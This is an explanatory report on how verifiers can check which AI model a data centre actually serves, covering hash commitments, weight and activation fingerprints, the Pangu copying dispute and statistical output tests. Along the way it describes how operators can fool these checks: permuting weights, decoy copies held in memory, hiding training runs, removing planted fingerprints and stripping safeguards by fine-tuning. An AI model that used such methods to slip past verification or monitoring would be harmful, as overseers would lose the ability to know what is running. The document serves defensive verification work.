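# Verifying which AI model is running in a data centre

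## The claim to be checked and who checks it

Verifying which AI model runs in a data centre means checking the operator's claim that its machines serve one particular model. The verifier, who may be a customer, an auditor, a regulator or a foreign government, has some reason not to take the operator's word for it. Technical papers call the operator the prover. The field borrows from computer security, machine learning and arms control, and it is young. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) counted only a handful of papers on verifying frontier AI between 2023 and 2025.

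Verification is difficult because nobody can see a computation from outside the machine. A server looks and sounds much the same whether it is running a licensed chatbot or a stolen one. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Effective AI Governance Requires Verification* (2025), an inspector who stands next to the machine without special tools will find out "essentially nothing" about what it is computing. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, the longer study behind that article, Harack, Trager and colleagues list what the inspector could perceive: the layout of the building, the inventory of hardware and the connections between machines. Even a full inventory doesn't show which model is running, because AI chips are general-purpose and any group of them can run any model that fits in its memory.

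### Weights, chips and commitments

In this report, an AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, together with the code that uses them. Training sets the weights by repeatedly adjusting them against data, and fine-tuning adjusts them a little further to shape the model's behaviour. Inference is running the finished model on a user's text to produce an answer, one word or part of a word at a time, and it doesn't change the weights. In a data centre, the model is a file in the memory of some chips, so the operator can overwrite it with another file without changing the hardware.

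The chips are processors built for the arithmetic that models need. A server is a single computer that contains a few of these chips. Servers are stacked in a cabinet called a rack, and a fast network joins many racks into a cluster. Baker and colleagues distinguish the cluster, which is equipment, from the data centre, the facility that houses one or more clusters.

Suppose an operator declares a cluster of 100,000 AI chips and says that it serves one model, M, with a trillion weights. At 8-bit precision each weight takes one byte, so M takes up about one terabyte, which fits on a disk the size of a hand. If each server has eight chips with 200 gigabytes of memory each, five chips can hold M and the other three leave room for the users' text. The cluster has 12,500 such servers, and each could run its own copy of M or a different model.

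The verifier wants to know which file is M, but the operator will not hand over a terabyte of its most valuable secrets. A cryptographic hash function can identify the file without revealing it. The function is a fixed procedure that turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. The same file always gives the same string, and changing one bit of one weight gives a completely different string. Nobody knows a practical way to build a second file with the same string, or to recover the file from its string.

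An operator that hands over the hash of M has made a commitment. When the verifier challenges it months later, the operator produces the file, probably inside a secure facility that both sides trust, and the verifier's software hashes it again. If the strings match, the file is the one the operator committed to. Harack and colleagues describe a useful extension in which the operator commits to many pieces of data and reveals only a small fraction, which the verifier picks at random. The example operator could commit once to the weights, and then to each prompt and answer as the cluster handles it.

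A commitment binds the operator to a file but does not show that the chips ever loaded it. An operator could make a valid commitment to M and still run a different model. A hash also cannot be used to identify near-copies, so the two sides have to agree beforehand which modified versions still count as M.

### Four different claims

"Model M is running here" can mean at least four things:

1. This output came from M.
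2. Nothing but M ran on this cluster.
3. M is not running anywhere else.
4. M has some required property, such as having passed an evaluation (a set of tests, for instance for dangerous capabilities).

It can be true that every customer's output came from M even if M was not the only model running. Suppose that 12,000 of the example servers run M and produce all the customers' answers, while the other 500 servers, with 4,000 chips, train an undeclared successor.

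Baker and colleagues offer the most detailed scheme for sorting such claims, adapted from a framework of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites. The scheme divides verification into four subgoals. Subgoal 1A is to check that declared work happened as declared, and 1B is to check that this work has the properties the rules require. Subgoal 2A is to check that known clusters do no large-scale work beyond what the operator declared, and 2B is to check that there are no hidden clusters.

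The claim that an output came from M falls under subgoal 1A. This subgoal also covers whether M was trained with the data and code that the operator declared. Someone who only wants to know which model is answering can ignore that part. The claim that M has a required property falls under 1B, which depends on 1A because a test result for M is useless if the server is running a different model.

Verifying that "nothing but M ran" requires two subgoals, because an operator could run another model off the books (2A) or on the books under M's name (1A). Meeting both still leaves a gap. Baker and colleagues limit their scheme to large-scale work, which they define as thousands of high-end chips over several months. An operator could therefore satisfy 2A in full while one server out of 12,500 ran some other model, which would make the claim false.

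The fit is worst for the claim "M is not running anywhere else", because subgoal 2B is a search for clusters and M is a file. A copy could run on one undeclared eight-chip server, which is hundreds of times smaller than the threshold. Another copy could run in a different declared data centre under a different model's name, which would be a failure of subgoal 1A. Baker and colleagues accept that small deployments of a frontier model mostly escape their methods. They suggest that on-chip security features and devices that intercept network traffic might close the gap, provided that every copy of the weights stays encrypted and only suitably equipped chips can decrypt it.

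An operator can show evidence that an output came from M, or that M passed a test, but it can't show that there is no other model or copy. Harack and colleagues argue that negative claims like these carry a much heavier burden of proof. Copies of a file can't be fully accounted for, but a cluster has a finite number of chips, so every chip-hour that the verifier can account for as work on M was unavailable for anything else.

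### Who asks, and why

Customers want to check which model is running because they pay for a named model and can't see which one answers. Many buy through a relay or reseller, which can cut its costs by sending some requests to a cheaper model while charging for the advertised one, as *KBF* (2026), a paper on auditing such services, points out. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) separates substitution, where the seller replaces every answer, from dilution, where it replaces only a fraction. Dilution is harder for the buyer to detect. *API-TAIL* (2026) treats small fractions as the economically important ones, because they save the seller money and leave most responses unchanged.

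*AgentProv* (2026) cites a 2025 audit that flagged 11 of 31 commercial endpoints for Llama, Meta's family of downloadable models, because their outputs did not follow the expected distribution. This does not prove fraud, since a compressed version of the right model can also shift the outputs. *AgentProv* also warns that a difference in the system prompt (the standing instructions that a provider puts ahead of the user's text) can be enough to make a text-based test wrongly flag an honest provider. The customer needs to know only that this output came from M, not what the rest of the cluster is doing.

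An evaluator may test one version of a model while the company serves another. Harack (2026) writes in *AI Verification* that developers generally let evaluators do little more than ask a model questions and read its responses. To apply its findings to the model that the public uses, the evaluator has to show that it questioned the same one. One claim that Amodo, a hardware engineering firm building a pilot verification system, considers worth checking is that the model on some set of chips is a specific one that has passed certain evaluations (*AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*).

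When an owner suspects theft, it is the owner who wants to establish whether M is running somewhere it should not be. The suspected operator has claimed nothing and will probably deny everything. Instead of stealing the weights, a competitor might train its own model on M's answers, a practice known as distillation. The resulting model has different weights, which match no commitment to M. Willison (2026) records a call for "a crack down on industrial-scale distillation operations", so the industry takes distillation seriously too.

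States may want all four claims checked. If governments agree to run only approved models, each will want to know that the others' clusters run nothing else, that no further copies or clusters are hidden, and that the approved models have the properties they were approved for. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI, gives "no undeclared models are in deployment" as a likely treaty provision in *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026). Baker and colleagues add a more cooperative case, in which one state gives others remote access to a specific model and the recipients want to be sure they are getting the model they were promised.

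Diplomacy has not yet produced a specific claim to check. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed on an AI dialogue and a channel for incidents (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). In November their leaders agreed that humans should stay in charge of military AI, but neither side explained how that would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). The pressure for something more exact comes partly from employees of the leading AI companies, more than 1,200 of whom asked the US government in July to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) addresses the intermediate step of turning governance goals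 into concrete claims that someone could check.

### Levels of access

What a verifier can establish depends on what the operator lets it see.

| Access | What the verifier gets | What it can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Answers to its own prompts | Statistical evidence that those answers came from M |
| Logs | Records of prompts, answers, settings and jobs | Whether the operator's account is consistent with itself |
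| Weights | The file, or use of it in a facility both sides trust | M's properties; with logs, whether sampled outputs came from M |
| Hardware evidence | Reports signed by chips, hashes of network traffic, power readings | Whether anything but M ran |
| Physical entry | Chip counts, cabling, seals, cameras | Whether the hardware evidence is genuine and complete |

A verifier who sees only a model's outputs is in the same position as any customer. Baker and colleagues list three weaknesses of checking a public product this way. The check misses deployments that are not public. A dishonest operator might recognise the test from the prompts or the network address, and answer it with the model they claim to run. The model's behaviour also does not show its history, such as whether someone removed its safeguards by fine-tuning.

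Hardware evidence can be much more exact. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes attestation, in which a protected area of a chip signs a report on the code it runs, so that an outsider can tie a particular output to a particular model. Attestation is mostly unavailable to customers. According to *Beyond Training*, neither Google's Vertex AI nor Amazon's Bedrock offers this protection to users of its inference service, and Anthropic and OpenAI don't document any such feature. Experts disagree about the prospects for hardware evidence between rival states. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* reports expert estimates ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars, for production at scale, to impossible.

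An inspector who walks the whole hall but has neither logs nor weights learns less about which model is running than a customer with an ordinary account, so the rows of the table are not ranked by how much each checker can learn. Entry does allow an inspector to count chips, examine them for tampering, audit security and install cameras, as MIRI's *Summary* (2026) sets out. Harack and colleagues think that operators could tolerate such visits fairly well, because a person in a data centre is very unlikely to pick up secrets by eye. The visit is uninformative about the model for the same reason.

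Serious proposals combine several kinds of access. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a design in which devices on the cables hash everything that enters or leaves a cluster of roughly 100,000 chips or more. The verifier receives only the hashes, and the operator keeps the data. When the verifier challenges some of the hashes, the operator sends the matching data to a separate secure cluster, which repeats the computation and checks whether it followed the rules. The design also relies on physical monitoring of the site, because a cable that bypassed the devices would defeat the scheme.

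None of the access in the table can show that M is not running anywhere else, because all of it concerns one site. For other sites, a government needs different sources of evidence. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) sorts these by the consent they require. Those it calls national technical means need little or no access from the suspected state, others need that state's approval, and others need rules about the chips themselves.

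### False alarms and missed violations

A test can fail by flagging honest work, which is a false alarm, or by passing dishonest work, which is a missed violation. Suppose that the example operator sends one answer in a thousand to a cheaper model and logs it as M's. The verifier draws some logged answers at random and recomputes them with M. If recomputing always exposes a substitute, the chance of catching at least one is

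1 − (1 − p)^k

where p is the share of false records and k the number of checks. Cankaya and colleagues work out the case above: with p at 0.1 percent, 3,200 checks succeed 96 percent of the time, which leaves a 4 percent chance of missing the violation. The total number of answers does not appear in the formula, so a huge cluster needs no bigger sample than a small one.

The formula assumes that an honest answer never fails the check. If one honest answer in a thousand fails by accident, an honest operator gets about 3.2 flags in 3,200 checks and a cheating operator gets about 6.4. A verifier that accuses at the first flag will accuse the honest operator 96 percent of the time. If it waits for seven flags, it wrongly accuses the honest operator in about 4 percent of cases but misses the cheating operator in more than half. With 32,000 checks, the expected counts rise to 32 and 64, and a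 threshold of 48 flags reduces both error rates to about 2 percent or less.

How often a test is run also matters. *API-TAIL* allows its test to flag an honest endpoint up to 10 percent of the time. A customer can tolerate that rate, but a treaty inspectorate that ran such a test every day would accuse an honest state about 36 times a year. Repetition can also help the verifier. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated an operator that hides a training run by varying its workload. The best disguise escaped their detector in up to 73 percent of five-minute observations. Over a whole day, the detector still caught at least 87 percent of such runs, with a false alarm rate of 0.1 percent per run.

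How many false alarms are tolerable depends partly on what happens after one. Baker and colleagues propose graded responses to ambiguous findings, starting with a request for clarification and a focused investigation, with pauses and penalties only later. Under such rules, an operator flagged by mistake has to give an explanation but faces no immediate penalty, so the verifier can use a more sensitive test.

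Small violations are still hard to detect. One server is 0.008 percent of the example cluster. If the operator runs another model on it and logs that server's answers as M's, 3,200 perfect checks have only about a 23 percent chance of catching the swap. Raising that chance to 96 percent takes about 40,000 checks. If the server's work never enters the log, sampling the log cannot reveal it, and the verifier has to account for the chips instead.

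## Recording which weights count as the model

Nobody can test the claim "this cluster runs M" until both sides agree on what M is. For the example operator, the obvious reference is a hash of M's one-terabyte weight file. A single hash of the whole file would work, but checking any part of the file would then require hashing all of it.

### Hashing a terabyte in blocks

A Merkle tree, a standard cryptographic construction, avoids this. The operator cuts the file into a million blocks of one megabyte and hashes each block. It then joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats the process until one value, the root, remains after 20 rounds. With the widely used hash function SHA-256, the root is 32 bytes long. The operator gives it to the verifier as its commitment.

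If the verifier later asks for block 700,000, the operator sends that block with 20 hashes (640 bytes in total) from the neighbouring branches, and the verifier recomputes the path up to the root. The other 999,999 blocks stay private. Many processors can also share the hashing. At one gigabyte per second each, one processor needs about 17 minutes to hash M, and a hundred need about ten seconds. Checking random blocks cannot replace hashing the whole file, because if the operator has altered one block, a sample of 3,200 will include it only 0.3 percent of the time.

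Newer designs match the hash tree to the model's structure. *Structure-Aware Merkle Trees for Tamper-Localizable Dataset and Model Integrity* (2026) uses one leaf for each tensor, a named array of weights such as one matrix in one layer, and includes the tensor's name, number format and shape in the hash. A mismatch then identifies a particular tensor rather than a position in a byte stream. *Sentry* (2025) computes hashes on the AI chip and produces one value per layer and one for the whole model. For models that exceed a chip's memory, *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) loads and hashes them in chunks. According to the same paper, related models share components, which the verifier needs to check only once.

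### What else the record must list

The weights alone don't determine what the model does. The model specification also has to cover:

- the architecture, meaning how the arrays of weights connect;
- the numerical precision of the weights and of the arithmetic;
- the inference code, including the tokenizer, which cuts text into the word fragments (tokens) that the model reads;
- any standing system prompt;
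- the sampling settings, which control how randomly the model picks each token, and the random seed.

An operator could leave every weight in place but change the code so that some requests skip half of the layers, and the hash of the weights would still match. It would also match if the operator used an adapter, which is a small file of extra weights that the inference code adds to the main ones. An adapter can change the model's behaviour much as fine-tuning does, but it leaves the main weights unchanged. The record therefore needs a hash of every adapter, or a statement that there are none.

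Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, apply the same standard to model evaluations, requiring that the code and weights under test both be the ones in deployment. What else must be recorded depends on the check. A verifier who plans to recompute individual answers needs the random seed, which a customer can do without.

An exact hash is designed to change if any bit of the file changes. Rounding the weights from 16 bits to 8 or saving the same numbers in another file format therefore produces a new hash, just as swapping in a different model would. A cooperative operator can handle this by registering every version it serves. But the hash is nearly useless to an owner looking for a stolen copy, because the thief can change the hash by altering one bit.

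### Fingerprints in the weights

A weight fingerprint has to stay similar when someone modifies a model and differ between models with separate origins. Many proposals meet only the first requirement.

The simplest way to compare two models' weights is to write out each model's weights as one long list and compute the cosine similarity of the two lists, which is 1 if they are proportional and near 0 if they have nothing in common. In *HuRef*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2023) found that the direction of this list, treated as a vector, barely changes once a model's main training has converged. Models fine-tuned from Meta's LLaMA-7B kept a high similarity to it, while independently trained models had a similarity of almost zero. When the researchers trained a model away from its original direction, its performance quickly collapsed.

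A thief can change the direction without any training, however. Part of each layer computes, leaving out some constants,

Y = σ(XW₁)W₂

where X is the incoming data, W₁ and W₂ are matrices of weights, and σ is a simple function applied to each number separately. Each column of W₁ and the matching row of W₂ belong to one artificial neuron. If P is a matrix that reorders the neurons, then σ(XW₁P)PᵀW₂ equals Y again. The model gives the same answers as before, but its list of weights is scrambled.

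The attention part of the layer, which relates each token to earlier ones, gives the thief even more ways to disguise the weights. It uses two matrices, W_Q and W_K, only through their product W_Q W_Kᵀ. The thief can replace W_Q with W_Q C and W_Kᵀ with C⁻¹W_Kᵀ, for any invertible matrix C, without changing the product. For example, the thief can double one matrix and halve the other.

HuRef defeats these tricks by comparing products of weight matrices in which the changes cancel, since W_Q C C⁻¹W_Kᵀ equals W_Q W_Kᵀ. It builds three such products per layer, combines them with the embeddings (the lists of numbers that stand for tokens), and measures the cosine similarity between the two models' results. In the usual setting, with 4,096 rare tokens and the last two layers, the fingerprint is six tables of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers. It takes up 384 mebibytes (about 400 megabytes) whether the model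 has seven billion weights or a trillion.

The products can reveal details of the model, so Zeng and colleagues convert them into a picture of a dog and publish that instead. In a test, 72 people matched the pictures correctly 94.74 percent of the time. The image generator sometimes produces similar dogs for dissimilar models, so a serious verifier would want the underlying numbers.

HuRef works after light fine-tuning but fails after heavy retraining. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested it on descendants of Meta's Llama-2-7B, counting a score of 0.5 or more as a match. The score was 0.999 after further training on 1.8 billion tokens of mathematics, 0.46 after 13 billion tokens of mostly Chinese text, and 0.02 after 500 billion tokens of code. After structured pruning, which removes whole neurons or layers, scores ranged from 0.29 to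 0.57. Quantization, which stores the weights at lower precision, had little effect on the score for most models but made it unstable for one, OLMo 2. HuRef also works after merging, which averages the weights of several models. *REEF* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) recorded scores of about 0.999 between a merged model and each of its three sources.

Several later methods use only the weights. *AWM* matches the neurons in one model to those in the other, then compares the matrices directly. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes two methods, SELF and GhostSpec, that rely on singular values, which are numbers that stay the same when a matrix is reordered or rotated. *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026) applies a similar approach to a different group of weights. Its method and an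 adapted version of HuRef both separated 29 pairs of models perfectly, with an AUC of 1.0. This is a small test, and the paper leaves merged models, hostile fine-tuning and accidental matches in large registries for later work.

### Fingerprints in the model's internal activity

REEF, the method of Zhang and colleagues, ignores the weights and compares what happens when two models read the same text. The tester feeds 200 prompts to both and records the internal activity at the last token of each prompt, at layer 18. For each model this gives a matrix X with 200 rows. The product XXᵀ is a 200-by-200 table of how alike the model's responses to each pair of prompts are. After centring the two tables, K and L, the tester computes their overlap, a measure known as centred kernel alignment (CKA):

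CKA = ⟨K, L⟩ / (‖K‖ ‖L‖)

Reordering the neurons doesn't change the tables, and the two models can have different numbers of neurons.

Zhang and colleagues reported that Llemma, a mathematics model, had a similarity score of 0.996 with its parent, Llama-2-7B, even after training on another 700 billion tokens, about a third as many as Llama 2 was originally trained on. Scores stayed above 0.92 after structured pruning, and a merged model scored 0.94 to 0.96 against its sources. Unrelated models averaged about 0.22 at layer 18.

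That last figure did not hold up when Tang and colleagues ran REEF on 56 models from seven families. Unrelated pairs averaged 0.73, and all 672 passed the 0.5 threshold for being classed as related. Part of the cause is statistical. With 200 prompts and 8,192 neurons, even two sets of random numbers score 0.976, because each prompt's response resembles only itself, which leaves both tables nearly empty off the diagonal. A corrected formula lowers that score to 0.001, but unrelated trained models still score between 0.61 and 0.80 with the correction, compared with an average of 0.46 for the same architectures before training. Models that learn from similar text seem to develop similar internal representations.

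REEF may still work for ranking candidate source models. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) tested it on 34 models, and it ranked the true source first in 15 of 22 cases and in the top three in 21, with an AUC of 0.95 to 0.97. An investigator with a list of candidates could use that ranking, but a verifier who has to give a yes-or-no answer about a single model needs a threshold, and 0.5 is clearly the wrong one.

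Two methods from 2026 use other aspects of the activity. *AttnDiff* (2026) gives the model pairs of prompts with conflicting meanings and measures how its attention patterns differ. Its scores stayed above 0.98 for every pruned model it tested. Tang and colleagues' own method, TrFP, records how far each layer moves the model's internal state relative to where it was, how that step changes from layer to layer, and how far the state travels in total. All the figures below come from their tests. The first four columns give the similarity between a Llama model and a modified copy, and the last gives the share of unrelated pairs that the test correctly rejected.

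| Method | 13 billion tokens of further training | 700 billion tokens | Pruned from 7 to 1.3 billion weights | Neurons reordered | Unrelated pairs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw weights | 0.93 | 0.51 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 100% |
| HuRef | 0.46 | 0.02 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 100% |
| REEF | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0% |
| AttnDiff | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 29% |
| TrFP | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 100% |

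TrFP also averaged 0.88 for quantized copies and 0.81 for a merged model against its sources, and its fingerprint of a trillion-weight model takes up only 0.14 mebibytes. These figures come from its inventors, who used models of at most 14 billion weights. TrFP raised no false alarms in 672 comparisons, but the true false alarm rate could still be as high as 0.4 percent even if the comparisons were independent, which they can't be, since the models came from seven families. At that rate, searching a registry of 10,000 unrelated models would produce about 40 false matches.

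Reimplementing a fingerprint may also change its result. For a Llama 2 model trained on 1.8 billion tokens of mathematics, Zhang and colleagues reported a raw-weight similarity of 0.025, while Tang and colleagues reported 0.9996. Two parties relying on a fingerprint should therefore agree on both the threshold and the exact program that computes the fingerprint.

TrFP also depends on secret prompts. When Tang and colleagues trained a model to evade the test, its similarity fell towards −1 on prompts the attacker knew but stayed above 0.5 on the owner's private prompts. A verifier who runs its prompts on the operator's machines reveals them to the operator, so it would need new ones each time.

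### The Pangu dispute

On June 30, 2025, Huawei released the 72 billion weights of its model Pangu Pro MoE. Four days later, a group calling itself HonestAGI posted a paper on GitHub accusing Huawei of building the model from Qwen2.5-14B, a smaller model from Alibaba.

Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, used a much simpler method than HuRef. For each layer, they computed the standard deviation, or spread, of the weights in each of the four attention matrices. This gave them four curves from the first layer to the last, which they rescaled and compared with another model's curves. Pangu and Qwen had an average correlation of 0.927, while most pairs among the twelve models fell between 0.3 and 0.7. Pangu's and Qwen's curves for the rest of each layer also looked alike. As a check, they showed that models with a known parent kept the parent's curves after fine-tuning.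 One known case involved "upcycling", in which developers copy parts of an ordinary model to build a mixture-of-experts model, one that uses only some of its weights for each token. They believed that Huawei had upcycled Qwen to build Pangu.

The accusers' second piece of evidence was the line "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group" in Huawei's code, according to zhangxinyue (2025) in *Huawei Denies Plagiarism in Pangu AI Model*.

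Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab replied on July 5 that the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models", according to The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025). The lab pointed to its own architecture and to training on Huawei's Ascend chips. Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM* reported that the lab acknowledged using open-source code in some basic components. The lab said it had marked and licensed that code properly. Some commenters on Chinese developer forums argued that standard deviations can't establish that one model came from another. Alibaba had not commented by July 7. Someone deleted the GitHub analysis, but an archived copy survived, according to The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims*.

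The commenters had a point. The method reduces a 48-layer model to 192 numbers, and neighbouring layers tend to have similar values. Two smooth curves that both rise with depth will correlate whatever their origin, which is probably why unrelated models score well above zero. Twelve models make only 66 pairs, too few to estimate how often a score of 0.927 would arise by chance, and some pairs within the Qwen family reached 0.9. However, all four attention curves matched closely, and so did the known upcycled model and its parent. This evidence seems to justify an investigation but not to prove copying. The copyright line shows that Huawei reused code, which it admits, but is little evidence about the weights.

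A stronger fingerprint might not have settled the matter either, even though both sets of weights were public. According to Yoon and colleagues, Huawei reported training on 13 trillion tokens. HuRef's score for a Llama 2 descendant had dropped below the threshold after 13 billion tokens, a thousandth as many. Although a high HuRef score would have been strong evidence against Huawei, a low one wouldn't have cleared it. Huawei could have defended itself better with saved copies of the weights from the start of training onwards, with commitments dated before anyone accused it.

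### Fingerprints planted in training

An owner can also plant a fingerprint on purpose. In *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2024), the owner fine-tunes the model to give a chosen reply to a secret key, made of random text and an instruction such as the word "FINGERPRINT". To test a suspect model, the owner sends the key and looks for the reply, which requires no access to the weights. (Other fingerprints read from a model's outputs need no planting.)

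The paper claims that the planted reply persists through large-scale fine-tuning. *CTCC* (2025) reports that a reimplementation never worked on Llama 2 and Llama 3 after further fine-tuning, although the reimplementation used a lighter form of training to plant the reply, which may have weakened it. *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) reports a newer version that survived quantization and, for most models, fine-tuning on two common datasets. Deliberate removal is harder to withstand than accidental damage. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, 2025) presents attacks for a host that wants to hide the model. These attacks completely bypassed ten recent schemes while keeping the model useful.

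A more basic flaw is that the example operator trained M and knows the planted fingerprint's key, so it can plant the same reply in any other model. The technique helps an owner look for stolen copies, but it doesn't protect a verifier against the owner.

### Which changes make it a different model

Suppose the operator saves money by serving M at 4-bit precision instead of 8-bit, which shrinks the file to half a terabyte and lets it fit on three chips instead of five. The new file has a completely different hash, though a good fingerprint still matches. The two sides can still do an exact hash check if the operator declares the conversion procedure. The verifier repeats the procedure on M inside a facility both sides trust, and the result should have the same hash as the 4-bit file. Some procedures use sample text to decide how to round, so the record has to include that text too. The agreement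 determines whether the 4-bit version counts as M, and a customer who paid for full precision may well object to counting it.

A fingerprint can mislead when a model has been fine-tuned. Llama 2 and a version of it further trained on 500 billion tokens of code behave very differently, yet they score above 0.99 on both REEF and TrFP. A few hours of fine-tuning that removed M's safeguards would leave an even closer match. An evaluator or a treaty inspectorate therefore has to count the fine-tuned copy as a new model, with its own hash and tests. An owner whose model was stolen wants the opposite rule, under which every model derived from M still counts as M.

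If a model was made by merging the weights of three others, a fingerprint test gives a positive result for each of them, so there is no single answer to which model it is. The parties to an agreement could instead check whether a model descends from any model on a prohibited list, which fingerprints are better suited to show.

Distillation, training a model to imitate another's answers, leaves the weakest trace. *TokenPrint* (2026), which compares models by the tokens they favour, examined five "student" models that the Chinese company DeepSeek had made by training Qwen and Llama models on the output of its own R1, the "teacher". Each student's original base model ranked first or second among 33 candidates. But in a test on DeepSeek-V3, a close relative of R1, some Qwen3 models agreed with it slightly more often than any of the students did. The fingerprint reflected the weights that each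 student started from and did not identify the teacher.

Zhang and colleagues reported a success with FuseLLM, a model that started from Llama 2 and learned to imitate two others as well. REEF scored its similarity to those two models at 0.67 and 0.62, above the threshold. But Tang and colleagues found an average of 0.73 for unrelated models, so these scores are poor evidence that the models are related. If a competitor trained a student of M from newly initialised weights, the student would have no inherited weights for a weight fingerprint to detect.

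### From the file to the chips

A fingerprint, like a commitment, identifies a file but doesn't show that the chips have loaded it. Zeng and colleagues list this gap among the ways to cheat their scheme, since a company can fingerprint model A and serve model B. Their remedy is a cryptographic proof that ties both the fingerprint and the answers to the same commitment.

Hashing the weights on the chips, as *Sentry* does, is better evidence than hashing the file in storage. But the operator's own software would still compute and report the hash, so a verifier would have to trust that software unless the hardware could attest to it.

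The operator could keep a genuine copy of M in a server's memory for every inspection and answer users with a cheaper model. Each server has 1,600 gigabytes of chip memory and M takes up about 1,000, which leaves enough room for a second model of 100 gigabytes.

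## Testing the model from its outputs

A verifier with only a customer's account can sometimes catch such a swap by studying the model's answers. Asking the service which model it is doesn't help much, because the operator can write any name into the system prompt. Zhu, Ye and colleagues also point out in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) that the answer won't reveal a change of size, version or precision.

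The verifier has to compare many answers from the service with many from M, because two long answers usually differ even when both come from M. At each step, a model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary and draws one at random according to those probabilities.

### Model Equality Testing

In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) turned this comparison into a statistical test. They asked the service for ten continuations, each up to 50 tokens long, of each of 25 snippets of Wikipedia text in five languages. They collected another 250 answers from reference weights that they ran themselves. Because M's weights are secret, the example operator would have to run the committed file in a facility both sides trust and let the verifier collect the reference answers there.

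The next step is to measure how far apart the two collections are. For any two answers to the same prompt, the tester counts the positions at which both have the same token. If A is the average count over many pairs, the distance is

A(reference, reference) + A(service, service) − 2 × A(reference, service)

Suppose two reference answers agree at 12 positions on average, and so do two answers from the service. If a reference answer and a service answer also agree at 12 on average, the distance is 12 + 12 − (2 × 12) = 0. If they agree at only 9, the distance is 12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6. Statisticians call this distance the maximum mean discrepancy, and the rule for counting matches is its string kernel.

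Chance alone will make the distance differ from zero, so the test needs a threshold. Gao and colleagues drew both collections from the reference model 1,000 times, recorded the distances, and set the threshold so that only 5 percent of such comparisons would exceed it.

With ten answers per prompt, the test detected a typical altered model in 77.4 percent of trials. The alterations included rounding the weights to 4 or 8 bits and adding a watermark to the text. Rounding from 32 bits to 16 was much harder to detect. A version of the test that compares characters instead of tokens detected every swap between unrelated models. It detected a swap between Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.1 8B, an obvious substitute for a host that wants to save money, only 75 percent of the time.

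In the summer of 2024 the researchers tested 31 commercial endpoints (addresses at which a company serves a model) from nine companies, covering four Llama models. They accepted either 32-bit or 16-bit weights as legitimate, lowered the false alarm rate to 1 percent, and repeated each test ten times. Each test cost less than a dollar. The 11 flagged endpoints that *AgentProv* cites each failed at least half of their repetitions on at least one set of prompts. Perplexity's endpoints failed on every set. Its Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was, though the sample answers suggest a Llama with less random output rather than a different model. Liang co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed; the paper discloses this and states that no provider saw the results before publication.

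### One ordinary question at a time

Sending the same prompt ten times is conspicuous, so Zhu and colleagues designed a test that sends each prompt only once and takes its prompts from real conversations. For each prompt, the verifier generates 100 answers with M and scores them and the service's answer by how unlikely they are under M. The score is the average logarithm of each token's rank when M's possible tokens are ordered from most to least likely. If the service runs M, its answer is equally likely to land at any percentile among the 100. Over 100 prompts, the percentiles should spread evenly from 0 to 1, and a standard statistical test (Cramér–von Mises) flags the service if they don't.

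Zhu and colleagues measured how often the test flagged a service, averaged over every share of substituted traffic from none to all. The rate was about 86 to 90 percent when the host had added a hidden prompt that removes safeguards. For 4-bit copies of three small models, it was 39, 59 and 64 percent. For 8-bit copies, it was 5, 5 and 13 percent. The test also flags honest services 5 percent of the time, so two of the 8-bit results are no better than chance. An operator that had promised 16-bit weights could serve 8-bit ones with little risk of being flagged by this test.

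Hardware differences slightly raise the false alarm rate. When Zhu and colleagues ran the right model on a different type of chip, their test flagged it in 6 to 9 percent of trials, while an older method by Gao and colleagues flagged it in 8 to 14 percent. The older method also flagged one commercial endpoint in every trial because the service left out the space at the start of each answer. After Zhu and colleagues restored the space, the rate fell to 21 percent.

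### Tracking token probabilities

Some services return the logarithms of the probabilities from which the model drew each token, usually for the 5 to 20 most likely candidates. These numbers carry far more information than the token alone. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that sends the single letter "x" ten times, asking for one token each time. The test is repeated later, and the average log probability of each candidate token is compared between the two rounds. Averages are needed because the values vary even when nothing has changed. This happens partly because a server processes each request together with whatever other requests have arrived.

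In tests on 290 slightly altered versions of five small models, the method separated altered from unaltered models with an AUC of 0.915, compared with 0.670 for an older test, Model Equality Testing. It could also detect a single step of fine-tuning. Hourly checks for a year would cost 14 cents at GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $146 for Model Equality Testing.

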